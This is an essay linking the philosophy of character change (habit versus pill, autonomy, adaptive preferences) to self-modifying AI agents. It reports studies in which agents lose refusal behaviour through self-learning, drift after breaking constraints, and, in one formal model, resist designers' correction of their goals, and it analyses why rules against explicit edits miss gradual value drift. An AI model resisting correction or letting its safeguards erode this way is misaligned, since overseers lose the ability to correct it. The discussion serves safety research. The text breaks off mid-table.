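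Some philosophers think tracing is unnecessary. Flummer's *In Defense of Tracing* (2016) reports Matt King's argument that recklessness or negligence fully explains the responsibility of people like the drunk driver. If we extended this argument to Greg, we might blame him for how he treated his classmates and for ignoring the warnings, but not for the character that resulted.

The stingy man is more like Jeff, because he set out to change. He can take credit for particular gifts he didn't foresee. He also can't plead ignorance if he overshoots and becomes a spendthrift, at least if he has read Aristotle's advice to lean toward the opposite extreme, as people do when straightening a bent stick. The relief clerk, who grew generous without meaning to, is more like Greg, except that the clerk changed for the better.

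None of this favours practice over a pill. The standard example of tracing is a man who alters his own brain with a chemical. If the stingy man knowingly takes a pill that will make him generous, we can trace his later gifts to a definite moment, which we often can't do when change is gradual. If he then gives away the rent money, the pill doesn't excuse him. It would excuse the man whose coffee was drugged, just as Shabo excuses a motorist whose iced tea somebody has spiked.

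### Can anyone be responsible for what they are like?

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that tracing never reaches a satisfactory starting point. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The free actions that concern us are those people do for a reason.
2. What people do for a reason depends on what they are like mentally.
3. So to be truly responsible for what they do, they must be truly responsible for what they are like mentally, at least in some respects.
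4. To be truly responsible for that, they must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in making themselves so.
5. They can make such a choice only if they already have values or preferences to choose by.
6. To be truly responsible for the result, they must be truly responsible for those earlier values.
7. So they must have consciously chosen those values as well.
8. That choice required still earlier values.
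9. The series never ends, and nobody can complete an infinite series of choices.
10. So nobody is truly morally responsible for anything.

He also gives a simpler version, in which heredity and early experience determine what people are like to begin with, whether they try to change, and how well they succeed. If chance also plays a part, it doesn't make them responsible, because nobody is responsible for chance. The stingy man started giving because he was ashamed of himself, and he presumably owes his capacity for shame to his parents.

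Strawson uses "true" responsibility to mean the kind that would make sense of eternal punishment in hell or reward in heaven. He thinks ordinary choices convince us that we have it. In his example, you are about to buy a cake with your last ten-pound note, and someone outside the shop is collecting money for Oxfam. It seems completely clear that what you do next is up to you.

Most of the steps follow easily once we accept the third and fourth. In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman challenges the idea that responsibility requires people to create themselves. Some of our commonsense ideas about moral luck support this requirement and others contradict it, Hartman argues, so common sense can't establish it.

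Aristotle's word "partly" suggests another reply. We hold a carpenter responsible for a wobbly table even though she didn't make the wood. Similarly, the stingy man may be responsible for what he did with the character he started with. Strawson could accept this, because he denies only ultimate responsibility and agrees that people can change themselves. His argument applies equally to practice and pills. If it succeeds, the man deserves no ultimate credit for either, and we still don't know whether one of them is more likely to leave him with desires that are his own.

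### The fox and the grapes

Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) gives the best-known account of desires that people seem not to have formed for themselves. A fox can't reach some grapes, so he declares them sour and stops wanting them. Elster calls the result an adaptive preference, a desire that has shifted to fit the available options without the person intending it. He contrasts this with character planning, in which people change their desires deliberately. A man who loses his savings and finds himself saying that money never mattered may have formed an adaptive preference, whereas training himself to care less about money would be character planning.

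Both men now want what they can have, so it is hard to say exactly where they differ. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three suggestions in Elster and rejects them all:

- Adaptive preferences have causes, while people engineer planned ones. But planned preferences have causes too.
- Adaptive preferences form unconsciously. But so does the desire for food or sleep, and nobody thinks that hunger threatens our autonomy.
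- Drives produce adaptive preferences, while desires about desires produce planned ones. But a desire about desires may itself be suspect.

Colburn supports the last objection with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and wishes she had no such disobedient desires. If her wish prevails, it is hard to believe she has become more autonomous.

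*Sour grapes and character planning* (Bovens, 1992) proposes that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences, while sour grapes does not. As Colburn explains the idea, the fox changes his ranking of particular things without reconsidering what makes things of that kind desirable. Suppose a man fails to get a flat by the sea and says he prefers the one he got, beside a car park. If he still thinks sea views are delightful and car parks ugly, his preferences don't fit together. A man who had planned the change would also have revised his view of what makes a flat desirable.

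Incoherence is a good warning sign, but testing for it seems to miss some cases. If a fox came to dislike all fruit and forgot he had ever liked it, his preferences would be coherent even though they had adapted without his intending it. Colburn reports a similar objection from David Zimmerman, who thinks Bovens is wrong to focus on what the preferences are about.

Colburn proposes that the trouble with adaptive preferences is covert influence. On his view, autonomous people decide for themselves what is valuable and live accordingly. An influence is covert if it can explain a person's desire only while it is hidden from them. Suppose a cinema flashes pictures of ice cream on the screen too quickly for anyone to notice, and a woman in the audience decides she would love some. She thinks she wants it because it is delicious. If she learned about the pictures, she would either find a reason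 of her own to want the ice cream or regard her desire as an unwelcome craving. Likewise, the fox in the fable can't go on believing the grapes are sour once he realises he believes it only because they are out of reach.

The stingy man passes this test more easily, since he can tell the whole story of the box and remain generous. The relief clerk also passes, because he could find out why he changed without changing back, even though he has never thought about it. Colburn objects only to explanations that have to stay hidden, so he doesn't object to every desire that grows unnoticed.

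But practice may sometimes work covertly. If the stingy man came to value giving only to relieve cognitive dissonance, for instance, this might not have worked had he noticed himself doing it. Colburn allows in a footnote that a person may openly choose to undergo covert methods, for instance by letting an expert apply them. That answer covers the stingy man, but it would also cover a man who went to a hypnotist, and presumably one who took a pill.

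A pill might even work better than practice for some aims. Elster admits in *Sour Grapes* that he had once been too enthusiastic about the idea that people can choose their own characters. Some states come only as by-products of doing something else, and trying to reach them gets in the way. Insomniacs make things worse by trying to fall asleep, though a sleeping pill may help them. Similarly, if being generous means thinking about other people, a man who spends the year monitoring his own generosity might make it harder for himself to become generous.

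### Ann and Beth

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele describes two women who end up with the same values through very different histories. Ann is a very hard-working philosopher who developed her devotion to philosophy through her own efforts. Beth is equally talented but has wider interests and gets less done. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he has brainwashers give her Ann's values and remove the ones that compete with them, without her knowledge. Beth finds that she now cares about philosophy above everything else, and when she thinks it over, she approves.

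Harry Frankfurt holds that a person's freedom depends on whether she identifies with the desires that move her, not on where they came from. Beth would therefore be as free as Ann. Mele argues instead that Beth's new values are not autonomous, because the brainwashers bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life.

Mele's example gives good reason to think that history matters, but it is poor evidence that practice matters, because the two histories differ in so many ways. Ann changed slowly, by her own efforts and for her own purposes, while Beth changed suddenly, without her consent and for the dean's purposes. Suppose Beth had wished for five years that she cared more about philosophy, read everything she could find about the procedure, and booked it herself. The brainwashers would have used the same method, but it would be much harder to say that her new values weren't hers.

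Beth's case is also a problem for Colburn. Someone who learns about the hidden pictures in the film can ask whether she has reasons of her own to want ice cream, because her other values are intact. If Beth learns what the dean did, she will also look for reasons, but she will probably find the reasons the brainwashers gave her.

In *Neuroethics* (2007), Neil Levy defends a parity principle, which treats changing people by acting on their brains as morally equal to changing them through their surroundings, unless there is some further reason to distinguish the two. One version rests on the controversial claim that the mind extends into the things people think with, such as notebooks. A weaker version, which doesn't need that claim, holds that if a feature of a change in the brain makes us object to it, the same feature counts equally against a change in the environment. For example, if a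 pill is wrong because it manipulates someone, an advertisement that manipulates them to the same degree is just as wrong.

Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer argue in *Moral Enhancement: Do Means Matter Morally?* (2015) that the difference between direct and indirect methods matters only because it tends to coincide with the difference between active and passive ones. Active methods require the person to take part in bringing about the change, while passive methods work on the person without requiring such effort. They think passive methods are more likely to compromise people's autonomy and disrupt their identity, though such methods can be ethical with the right safeguards.

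An indirect method can still leave a person passive. The cinema's pictures reach people through their eyes, so they are an indirect method, but the audience is passive. Someone who learns to calm her own brain activity by watching it on a screen is active, even though she is trying to change her brain. Levy could accept this and say that passivity is one of the further reasons his principle allows for. The dispute is therefore partly about whether taking part matters in itself or only because of what usually accompanies it.

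### Two hard cases

Practice is usually slow, people take part in it and can stop partway, and others can see them doing it. We can find out which of these features matter by looking at cases that have some of them but not others.

In one case, a colleague secretly conditions the stingy man. For a year, she arranges something pleasant whenever he gives to the shelter, such as having a favourite song playing in the office when he arrives. He comes to love giving and doesn't know why. In another case, the man thinks for five years about whether to become generous, talks to people who have taken a pill that made them generous, and then takes one himself.

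| Case | Slow? | Does he perform the acts? | Can he stop partway? | Can others see it happening? | Did he knowingly agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year at the box | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secret conditioning | Yes | Yes | Yes, but he doesn't know there is anything to stop | They see the gifts but not the cause | No |
| A pill after long reflection | No | No | No | Only if he tells them | Yes |
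| The relief clerk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The two cases suggest that knowing about a change and agreeing to it matter more than the usual features of practice. The conditioned man's change had nearly all of those features, but the colleague still seems to have taken something from him. The generosity of the man who reflected and then took a pill still seems to be his own, even though his change had almost none of them.

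The slowness of practice seems to matter least. Practising for a year gives the man time to reconsider, but it also makes the change harder to notice, as Aristotle saw. If practice worked in a week and he could still stop on any day, he would lose little except some time to reconsider.

A man who becomes generous by putting money in a donation box every morning deserves more credit than one who takes a pill to become generous. Taking the pill requires one good decision, while the practice requires a couple of hundred, many of them on mornings when he would rather keep the money. But effort isn't what makes a trait someone's own. Some people are kind from early childhood without ever working at it, and nobody thinks their kindness is any less their own. Giving every day may also teach a person what is good about giving. The man who took the pill would have to learn this afterwards, when he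 already wanted to give and was no longer in a good position to doubt that it was good.

Visibility matters mainly to other people. The man's wife has an interest in what he does with their money, and she can object to a daily coin more easily than to a pill she knows nothing about, so he has good reason to tell her. But visibility has little to do with whether the desire is his, because people can also change their minds in private, by reading.

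Agreement can't be the whole explanation. The relief clerk never agreed to become generous, yet his generosity seems to be his own. The obedient wife might agree to train herself to enjoy washing the dishes, and spend a year doing it, and we would still have doubts about whether the enjoyment was her own. The clerk's old values continued to influence him throughout the change. On any day he could have noticed that he was giving away more of his salary and decided against it, and nobody was steering him or hiding anything from him. The wife judged the change by a standard that her upbringing had given her little chance to question. Everyone's first standards come from their upbringing, as Strawson would point out, so she differs from other people only in degree.

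Most plausibly, a new desire is a person's own to the extent that they had a real chance to refuse it, using values that the source of the desire had not already fixed. A man who takes a pill after long reflection has this chance once, before he swallows it. The man at the box has a smaller chance every morning. Beth had none, and the conditioned man could refuse to give but could not refuse the conditioning. If so, Levy is right that the method doesn't matter in itself, and Focquaert and Schermer are right to want more safeguards for passive methods, which can more easily deprive people of the chance to refuse.

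Practice has a large advantage even over a pill that someone takes freely, because people can be wrong about what they want to become, and practice gives them the chance to stop. A pill that wore off after a month wouldn't have the same advantage, because the man deciding whether to take another would already have been generous for a month. A man who practices generosity by giving away coins has this problem to a lesser degree, since a month of giving probably changes him only a little. If becoming generous was a mistake for him, he may still be able to see that after a month, whereas the man who took the pill will most likely be delighted with the change.

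## Is an agent that trains itself by acting modifying itself?

After a year at the collection box, the stingy man may have changed his habits, feelings and values through his own actions, so it seems natural to say that he has modified himself. But researchers who study artificial agents often use "self-modification" for something more like a program rewriting its own code, and the man never altered his brain directly.

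Defining self-modification as rewriting one's own code or goals excludes both a man's year of practice and a relief clerk's unplanned change. Under that definition, an agent could acquire completely different goals without modifying itself. A broader definition, which counts any lasting change caused by an agent's own operation, includes both cases but also a child learning the way to school.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, set an especially high bar for self-modification. They divide a learning system into five parts: its learning procedure, the hypotheses it can represent, its architecture, the machine it runs on, and the process that chooses which changes to make. They call adapting some of these within a fixed learning framework "partial" self-modification, and reserve "true" self-modification for agents that can rewrite any of them.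 No human qualifies, because people can't move to different hardware. The definition suits their question of when unlimited self-change destroys an agent's ability to learn, but it doesn't help distinguish changing one's preferences through habit from changing them with a pill.

### Rules, mechanisms and criteria

Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, starts from a broad definition. A system modifies itself when its own functioning, and not solely an outside intervention, changes how it is organised. Koch then asks what exactly has changed, and distinguishes three kinds of thing:

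- A *rule* constrains what the system does. Nobody needs to have written it down, so a learned association counts.
- A *mechanism* changes rules.
- A *criterion* judges which changes to keep.

In neural network training, the weights (the numbers that determine the network's output) are rules, the optimiser that adjusts them is a mechanism, and the loss function that scores the network's errors is a criterion. In the stingy man, the tendency to keep his money is a rule, the learning process that practice starts is a mechanism, and his wish to think better of himself is a criterion. Giving one coin changes none of these unless it has a lasting effect.

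Koch sorts changes into four regimes by the deepest thing they reach.

| Regime | What changes | Example in people | Example in machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed | Nothing in the organisation | A reflex, over a few seconds | A program following a fixed table |
| 2. Local | A low-level rule | Learning an association | Adjusting weights, if the optimiser is part of the system |
| 3. Structural | A rule that controls other rules, or a mechanism | Revising a strategy for managing one's own worries | A system that includes a search for better versions of its own architecture |
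| 4. Evaluative | A criterion | A change in what someone ultimately values, though Koch thinks no case is established | No uncontroversial example |

A change is *blind* if the system has no representation of what is changing, and *reflexive* if such a representation helps to cause the change. A system can also have a representation that has no effect on the change. For example, someone who studied a complete map of their own brain still couldn't adjust a particular synapse. Whether a system is aware of a change is separate from how deep the change goes, so a deep change can be blind and a shallow one reflexive.

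A habit belongs in Regime 2, which covers any lasting change to a local rule, although Koch mentions "habituation" there in the biologists' sense, in connection with reflexes. The relief clerk's change was blind, because he never thought about it. The stingy man's change is reflexive, because he goes to the box only when moved by seeing himself as stingy.

Deliberate character training may also change how a person learns. Koch suggests testing for this kind of structural change by looking for effects across several different tasks, since a local change alters what someone has learned but leaves their way of learning much as it was. If the man set out next year to become patient, and his year at the box had made him better at training himself, that would be evidence of Regime 3.

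Changing an ultimate value reaches Regime 4 if the person had been using that value to judge other changes. In January the man asks whether practice is making him think better of himself. If by December he decides what else to change about himself by asking whether people have somewhere to sleep, his criterion has changed. Koch is cautious about such cases and thinks nobody has demonstrated one in which a person knowingly revised an ultimate criterion.

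This regime brings back Agnes Callard's dilemma about new values. If the old criterion approved the new one, the change still rests on the old criterion, and if something else approved it, we need to know what did. Koch doesn't solve this, but points out that a standard needs to stay fixed only while someone is judging by it. This describes practice well, since the man can judge his progress each morning by the standard he has that morning, even if the standard shifts over the year.

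### Where does the agent end?

All of these verdicts depend on where we draw the system's boundary. When an outside trainer adjusts a network's weights, the network isn't modifying itself. If we treat the network and its optimiser as one system, the same adjustment can count as self-modification. Koch warns that drawing a wider boundary only changes which system we're discussing, and doesn't make the smaller system modify itself.

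Under Koch's definition, the man's new habit easily counts as self-modification because the learning happens inside his own head. A pill is a harder case. He decides to swallow it, but a chemical from outside then changes him, so the answer depends on whether we include the pill in the system. The narrow definition covers the pill more readily than the habit.

It also implies, oddly, that the man whose colleague secretly conditioned him to love giving modified himself, because his own learning produced the change, even though she planned it. This is acceptable as long as we don't use the term "self-modification" to decide whose desire it is.

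### An agent that foresees what it will become

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked when the ability to self-modify is dangerous. Their agent has a policy, which is a rule that maps everything it has done and observed so far to its next action, and a utility function, which scores how things are going. At each step $t$ it chooses an action with two parts:

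$$a_t = (\check{a}_t, \pi_{t+1})$$

Here $\check{a}_t$ is the agent's action in the world and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy it will use at the next step. The agent avoids modifying itself by choosing its current policy again. In a second version of the model, it chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy.

Everitt and colleagues compared three ways in which such an agent might evaluate its options.

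| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later actions to come from | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present or its later policy | It wants a goal that anything satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | It doesn't care whether it self-modifies, and may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will actually have | It makes only harmless changes |

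Suppose an agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it reset its utility function to give the maximum score to every outcome. A hedonistic agent uses the bug because it will be perfectly satisfied afterwards. A realistic agent doesn't use it, because its later self would stop trying to win, which is bad according to its current utility function.

The proof for the realistic agent assumes that its current policy is the best one by its original utility function. Switching to a worse policy would lower the agent's expected utility, so it doesn't switch. Its next policy is therefore just as good, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the option to self-modify is harmless to the agent's existing goals if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its changes and judges them by its current utility function. If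 its designers gave it the wrong goals, such an agent will resist their attempts to correct those goals.

An unnoticed habit may not fit this model at all. Everitt and colleagues say that standard learning algorithms do not modify their policy in the relevant sense. Such an algorithm responds differently after a thousand trials than after ten, but its policy is the same in both cases, because the policy takes the whole history as input. By the same reasoning, the relief clerk always had the policy of becoming generous after enough years of handing out money, and he never changed it.

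If we count a new habit as a new policy, then a person who doesn't notice it forming is an ignorant agent, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover that person. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the agent knows which of its actions modify it, and call relaxing this assumption an important next step. People often lack this knowledge. For example, Acland and Levy's gym-goers mostly failed to predict the habit they were about to form.

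Foresight might not be enough even then, because the model lets the agent choose its action and its next policy separately. The man at the box can't separate them, since giving the coin both helps the shelter and changes him. A smoker who foresees the craving perfectly may still smoke if today's pleasure outweighs the later harm. Everitt's agent would smoke for the pleasure and choose a next policy without the craving.

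The model also assumes that utility doesn't depend on the modifications themselves, so it doesn't cover the stingy man, who cares what kind of person he becomes. A realistic agent that cared only about money would never start giving in order to become generous, because by its present standard a generous successor would waste money.

### Small errors and large drift

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept most of this model but dropped the assumption that the agent always chooses the best action. They mainly study an agent whose initial choice has an expected utility at most $\epsilon$ below that of the best available choice. The agent discounts the future, so utility at each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as at the step before, where $\gamma$ is less than 1.

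Suppose the agent has changed by step $t$ in a way that will cost it $\delta$ from then on. Seen from the start, this loss counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$, and the agent tolerates it as long as that is no more than $\epsilon$. The expected loss at step $t$ can therefore be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where the second term is the most utility that the agent could ever get. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the most it could get is 10. The possible loss is 0.1 at the start, about 1 by step 23, and everything by step 45. An agent that was almost perfectly rational at the outset can end up pursuing nothing it originally cared about.

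Agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong knowledge do much better. For instance, an agent whose utility function is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ at each step loses at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, however long it runs. Because it optimises perfectly, it never adopts a policy that looks worse by its almost correct utility function.

The exponential loss is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will do this badly. They assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody can correct it. The loss also matters only to someone who cares about the distant future more than the agent does. But designers who do care might well build an agent that discounts the future, because long-range planning is too hard to compute.

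The result about imperfect knowledge gives no reassurance about habits, because its agents may be wrong about the world or about what is valuable but still know exactly which policy they are choosing. A person with an unnoticed habit is wrong about their own policy. Tětek and colleagues mention indirect routes to self-modification, such as influencing one's operator, but their model represents every change as a deliberate choice, separate from acting on the world.

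### Alexei and Emmy

Both theorems require a clear division between the agent and its world. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain why a real agent lacks one. They contrast Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives in the real world. Alexei affects the game only through the controller and sees it only on the screen, so he can treat himself as unchanging. Emmy is made of the same material as everything around her, and anything that can alter the world can in principle alter her.

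Demski and Garrabrant write that for an agent like Emmy, her future self is "just another part of the environment". They see no deep difference between building a successor that shares her goals and making sure that she keeps those goals herself. If she leaves a note by the door reminding her to take coins for the shelter, she changes both her surroundings and what she will do tomorrow. We could call this acting on the world or acting on herself, and no fact about the note makes one description more correct than the other.

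Emmy is also smaller than the world that contains her, so she can't hold a complete, detailed model of it, including herself. This makes the foresight that Everitt and colleagues require hard to achieve. She can still predict some effects, as the Indian families did when they began washing their hands before the monitoring started, but she can't expect to know every way her actions will change her.

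The distinction between modifying oneself and simply acting is useful even without a sharp line. A pill taken to become generous works almost entirely by changing the person who takes it, whereas paying an electricity bill hardly changes the payer. Daily giving is difficult to classify because it falls between these two cases.

### What changes in a language-model agent?

A language model generates text using weights that its developers set during training. An agent adds software that lets the model use tools, carry out tasks and often keep files. The agent can change in several ways, only some of which meet the definitions of self-modification.

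The model's weights normally stay fixed while the agent works on a task. What the agent has read and written so far affects what it does next, but Koch treats this as a change in the model's state or context, not in its parameters. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes how little of this change may last in agents that had a persona in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation. Once the prompt stopped asserting the persona, even fifteen turns of earlier conversation in character did not sustain it. The agents went back to identifying themselves as Claude, the underlying model, although rich conversation could keep the performance going for a while.

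Stored memories last longer. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a small experiment with one model, which began with instructions in its self-description to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty. The experimenter replaced this with a description that favoured quick, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories, and then restored the original. The agent's weights had not changed, but its memories kept it more decisive than it had been at first.

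*Agent Drift* (2026) calls this kind of feedback through shared memory "implicit self-modification of operational context". Some agents can also edit themselves explicitly. In *L3M* (2026), a system for building self-improving agents, each agent may freely rewrite its own copy of the files containing its instructions, personality and lasting memories. These files form the top of its system prompt.

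### Agents that learned the wrong lesson

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents become less safe as they learn from experience. A coding agent worked through software problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies that had helped. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this process, but only 54.4% when given its own summaries. Telling the agent to treat the summaries as references, not rules, raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

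In a simulation of customer service, an agent's behaviour stayed stable for many rounds and then became much worse at round 60. The logs showed that it had recently given an unreasonable customer a refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds bring high ratings. The researchers tested it with only ten questions every ten rounds, so they can't say exactly how sudden the change was. But a single rewarded act seems to have changed the agent's behaviour in a way that would take a person many repetitions.

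Retraining worked more gradually. Shao and colleagues had models set themselves coding problems and learn from solving them, and the models' safety declined over 200 steps of training. Safety could fall even when the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

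*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied personal assistants with fixed weights. Each could rewrite its operating instructions, how it handled memory or its tools while it worked on a series of ordinary tasks. The assistants received feedback on whether they had completed each task, but not on whether they had done it safely. The researchers then prevented further changes and gave new tasks to both the assistants and copies that had never changed.

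The changed assistants completed 47.2% of the new tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged copies. They also failed 43.9% of the safety tests, while the copies failed none, but this exaggerates the difference because the researchers had searched for tests that the unchanged copies would pass. Across all the candidate tests, the changed assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged copies failed 833 (24%). This comparison is fairer, though the search for failures also shaped those candidates.

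Many of the failures looked like habits that had spread to the wrong setting. An assistant would combine details from several sources for a task where this was useful, then do it everywhere. One assistant wrote a tool that removed sensitive information only when asked, so later tasks exposed that information by default.

*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports a similar drift in agents that repeatedly gained from breaking their constraints. Models that began well aligned came to behave more like unaligned ones. So an artificial agent's actions can change how it later behaves, without anyone intending it. It is harder to say whether they change anything like its character.

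### A notebook or a character?

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that language models lack what Aristotle would require for character, even though some contain internal representations of emotions that affect what they do. Zare thinks an artificial agent could have a hexis, or state of character, only if it met three conditions:

- Something must be at stake for it. A robot can ignore a sentence saying that its battery is low, but it can't ignore an empty battery.
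- Its past must become part of how it evaluates things, so that repeated experience strengthens or weakens its dispositions.
- It must have a lasting model of itself that ties this history to stable values.

A file of past events alone doesn't meet the second condition. Zare asks whether a retrieved memory changes how the agent evaluates new situations or merely gives it more text to read. The same question arises about people. Benjamin Franklin's notebook of faults helped him behave better, but if he had gone back to his old ways whenever he left it at home, we wouldn't say his character had improved.

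Zare proposes testing this by giving an agent a long history of interactions and checking whether it acts differently when nobody shows it the relevant memories. The change should also extend to new situations with the same moral structure. The coding agent that read its own summaries hasn't passed such a test. The retrained models come closer because their weights changed and they need no reminder, but what they acquired wasn't really a virtue.

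Zare also doesn't think that training a model is always different from habituation, since both can change internal structure. The important difference is whether the learner responds to the reasons that make an act good or only to an evaluator's approval. This is close to the difference between a man who comes to care about the shelter and one who enjoys the volunteers' thanks. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) are more hopeful that artificial agents could acquire virtues by practice, but they also want the resulting dispositions to last when incentives change.

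Zare's condition about stakes is the most doubtful of the three. A stake in what happens may be needed for fear or courage, but it is less obvious why an agent would need a vulnerable body to be reliably honest. Zare accepts that the argument does not prove the conditions are necessary. An agent can also modify itself without having a character, just as a person can acquire a habit of checking their phone that reveals nothing about their values.

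### Verdicts on particular cases

The broad definition gives the better answer, which is that an agent that trains itself by acting is modifying itself. It would be strange to deny this of someone whose own actions have changed what he wants, merely because he used no tool on his brain. But this label conveys very little until we add what changed, how deeply, and whether the agent knew. Koch's framework supplies those details, but some of its verdicts depend on where we choose to draw a boundary.

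The table applies four definitions. "Narrow" means directly rewriting whatever holds one's rules or goals, and "broad" means any lasting change that one's own operation causes. The entries for Everitt and colleagues and for Koch apply their definitions to several cases they don't discuss.

| Case | Narrow | Everitt and colleagues | Koch | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relief clerk's unnoticed change | No | No, if one policy covers his whole history | Yes: Regime 2, blind | Yes |
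| The stingy man's year at the box | No | No, for the same reason | Yes: Regime 2, reflexive; Regime 4 if his criterion changes | Yes |
| A pill that he chooses to take | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether the system includes the pill | Yes |
| A language model working on one task with fixed weights | No | No | No: Regime 1 | No, if nothing lasts |
| An agent whose stored memories shape later behaviour | No | No, if the memories count as part of its history | Yes, if the system includes the memory: usually Regime 2 | Yes |
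| An agent that rewrites its own instruction file | Yes | Yes, if the file is part of its policy | Yes, if the system includes the file: Regime 2 or 3 | Yes |
| A model that a fixed training program retrains on its own output | No | No: either an outsider changes it or one learning policy continues | Only if the system includes the training program: Regime 2 | Yes |
| A program that rewrites the code it uses to improve itself | Yes | Yes | Yes: Regime 3 | Yes |

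## Why do rules against explicit edits miss gradual change, and what could they cover instead?

Suppose the stingy man had an equally stingy uncle, who left him a fortune and wanted it to stay with someone careful. The will pays the man an income for life unless he takes a drug or has an operation that makes him more generous. He takes the income and puts a coin in the box every morning. Ten years later he is giving most of the money away, though he has never broken the terms of the will.

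Developers of AI agents are in much the same position as the uncle. They want an agent to keep the values they trained into it, and the easiest thing to forbid is rewriting its own code or goals. But that rule wouldn't have covered the customer-service agent that learned from one high rating to hand out refunds, because it hadn't rewritten its code or its goals.

### No single act is an edit, and each step is small

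An executor who checked on the man every day would find about 250 gifts a year and no drugs. Practice doesn't involve the kind of act the will forbids.

The uncle might have tried to close the gap by forbidding any act that changes his nephew noticeably. Suppose he could measure the man's attachment to money and forbade anything that weakened it by 1% or more. If each act removes a fraction $r$ of what remains, then the share left after $n$ acts is

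$$(1-r)^n$$

An act that weakens the attachment by 0.9% is within the limit, but a hundred such acts leave only about 40% of the original attachment ($0.991^{100} \approx 0.405$).

| Number of acts | Share left at 0.9% each | Share left at 0.09% each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 100 | 40% | 91% |
| 250 | 10% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 41% |

Making the limit ten times stricter only makes the same loss take ten times as long. To be sure that 95% of the attachment survived a hundred acts, the uncle would have to limit the loss from each act to about 0.05% and also limit the number of acts.

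These figures hold only if every act changes the attachment in the same direction. If each act were equally likely to strengthen or weaken it by 0.9%, the total change after a hundred acts would typically be only about 9%. A limit on the size of each step therefore works fairly well against random changes but badly against practice, which repeats changes in the same direction.

### The person who judges the next step has already changed

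The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates another difficulty with a story in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die. He then gets the same offer for a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He accepts because he would still be a pacifist and could save lives with the money.

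The original Gandhi might be willing to take five of these pills and keep 95% of his pacifism. But the decision about the sixth pill falls to the 95% Gandhi, who cares slightly less about pacifism and wouldn't mind going down to 90%. If every Gandhi is comfortable with losing another five points, he will keep taking pills until he has no pacifism left and is killing people.

Alexander thinks Gandhi could reasonably take the first pill, since a 99% Gandhi would behave almost exactly like the original and have a million dollars to give away. But he suggests that Gandhi commit himself in advance to stopping at five. For example, Gandhi could hand his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth. Alexander calls this kind of commitment a Schelling fence, because it relies on a "Schelling point", an option that people settle on because it stands out. In his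 everyday example, a man means to stop playing a computer game at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes seem harmless, and at 12:10 another ten seem just as harmless. Midnight makes a good fence because once he has passed it, there is no other obvious place to stop.

Once Gandhi is at 95%, he would like to move the fence to 90%, and the friend has to ignore him. The January note that the stingy man left with a friend is the same kind of fence.

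However, Gandhi's problem is easier than the stingy man's. Each of Gandhi's pills is an explicit edit, so a simple rule against such pills would stop him at the first one. He also knows what each pill does and can count them. The stingy man takes no pills, so that rule would not apply to him, and he may be as slow to notice the change in himself as Aristotle's patient is to notice an illness. He would have to set a limit on some visible sign of change, such as the share of his income he gives away.

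A society's decisions can also change the attitudes by which it judges later ones. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as a situation where decision A, which you might like, makes it substantially more likely that others will bring about decision B, which you oppose. One of his examples is gun registration, which might eventually lead to confiscation. Once people have to register their guns, they may come to see owning one as a privilege that the government grants and can take away, and they would then judge confiscation by that attitude.

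Volokh describes several other ways this could happen, but does not assume that it would. Busy people might reasonably ignore each new restriction because it is so small. Registration might also discourage some people from buying guns, leaving fewer owners to vote against confiscation.

Volokh sets aside people who worry that a decision will change their own minds, but his analysis seems to fit them if we count a person's later self among the "others". He also says people must often accept a risky first step. Some police forces have grown into police states, but we still accept having police. Likewise, an agent that refused to do anything that might eventually change its values could hardly learn anything.

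### Four kinds of rule

The uncle could have forbidden a mechanism, an effect, an intention, or too large a total distance from where his nephew began.

| What the rule forbids | The uncle's version | What it catches | Harmless learning it forbids | What an overseer must measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Taking a drug or having an operation that increases generosity | The pill, but not the box | Little, apart from harmless edits | Which procedures the man has had |
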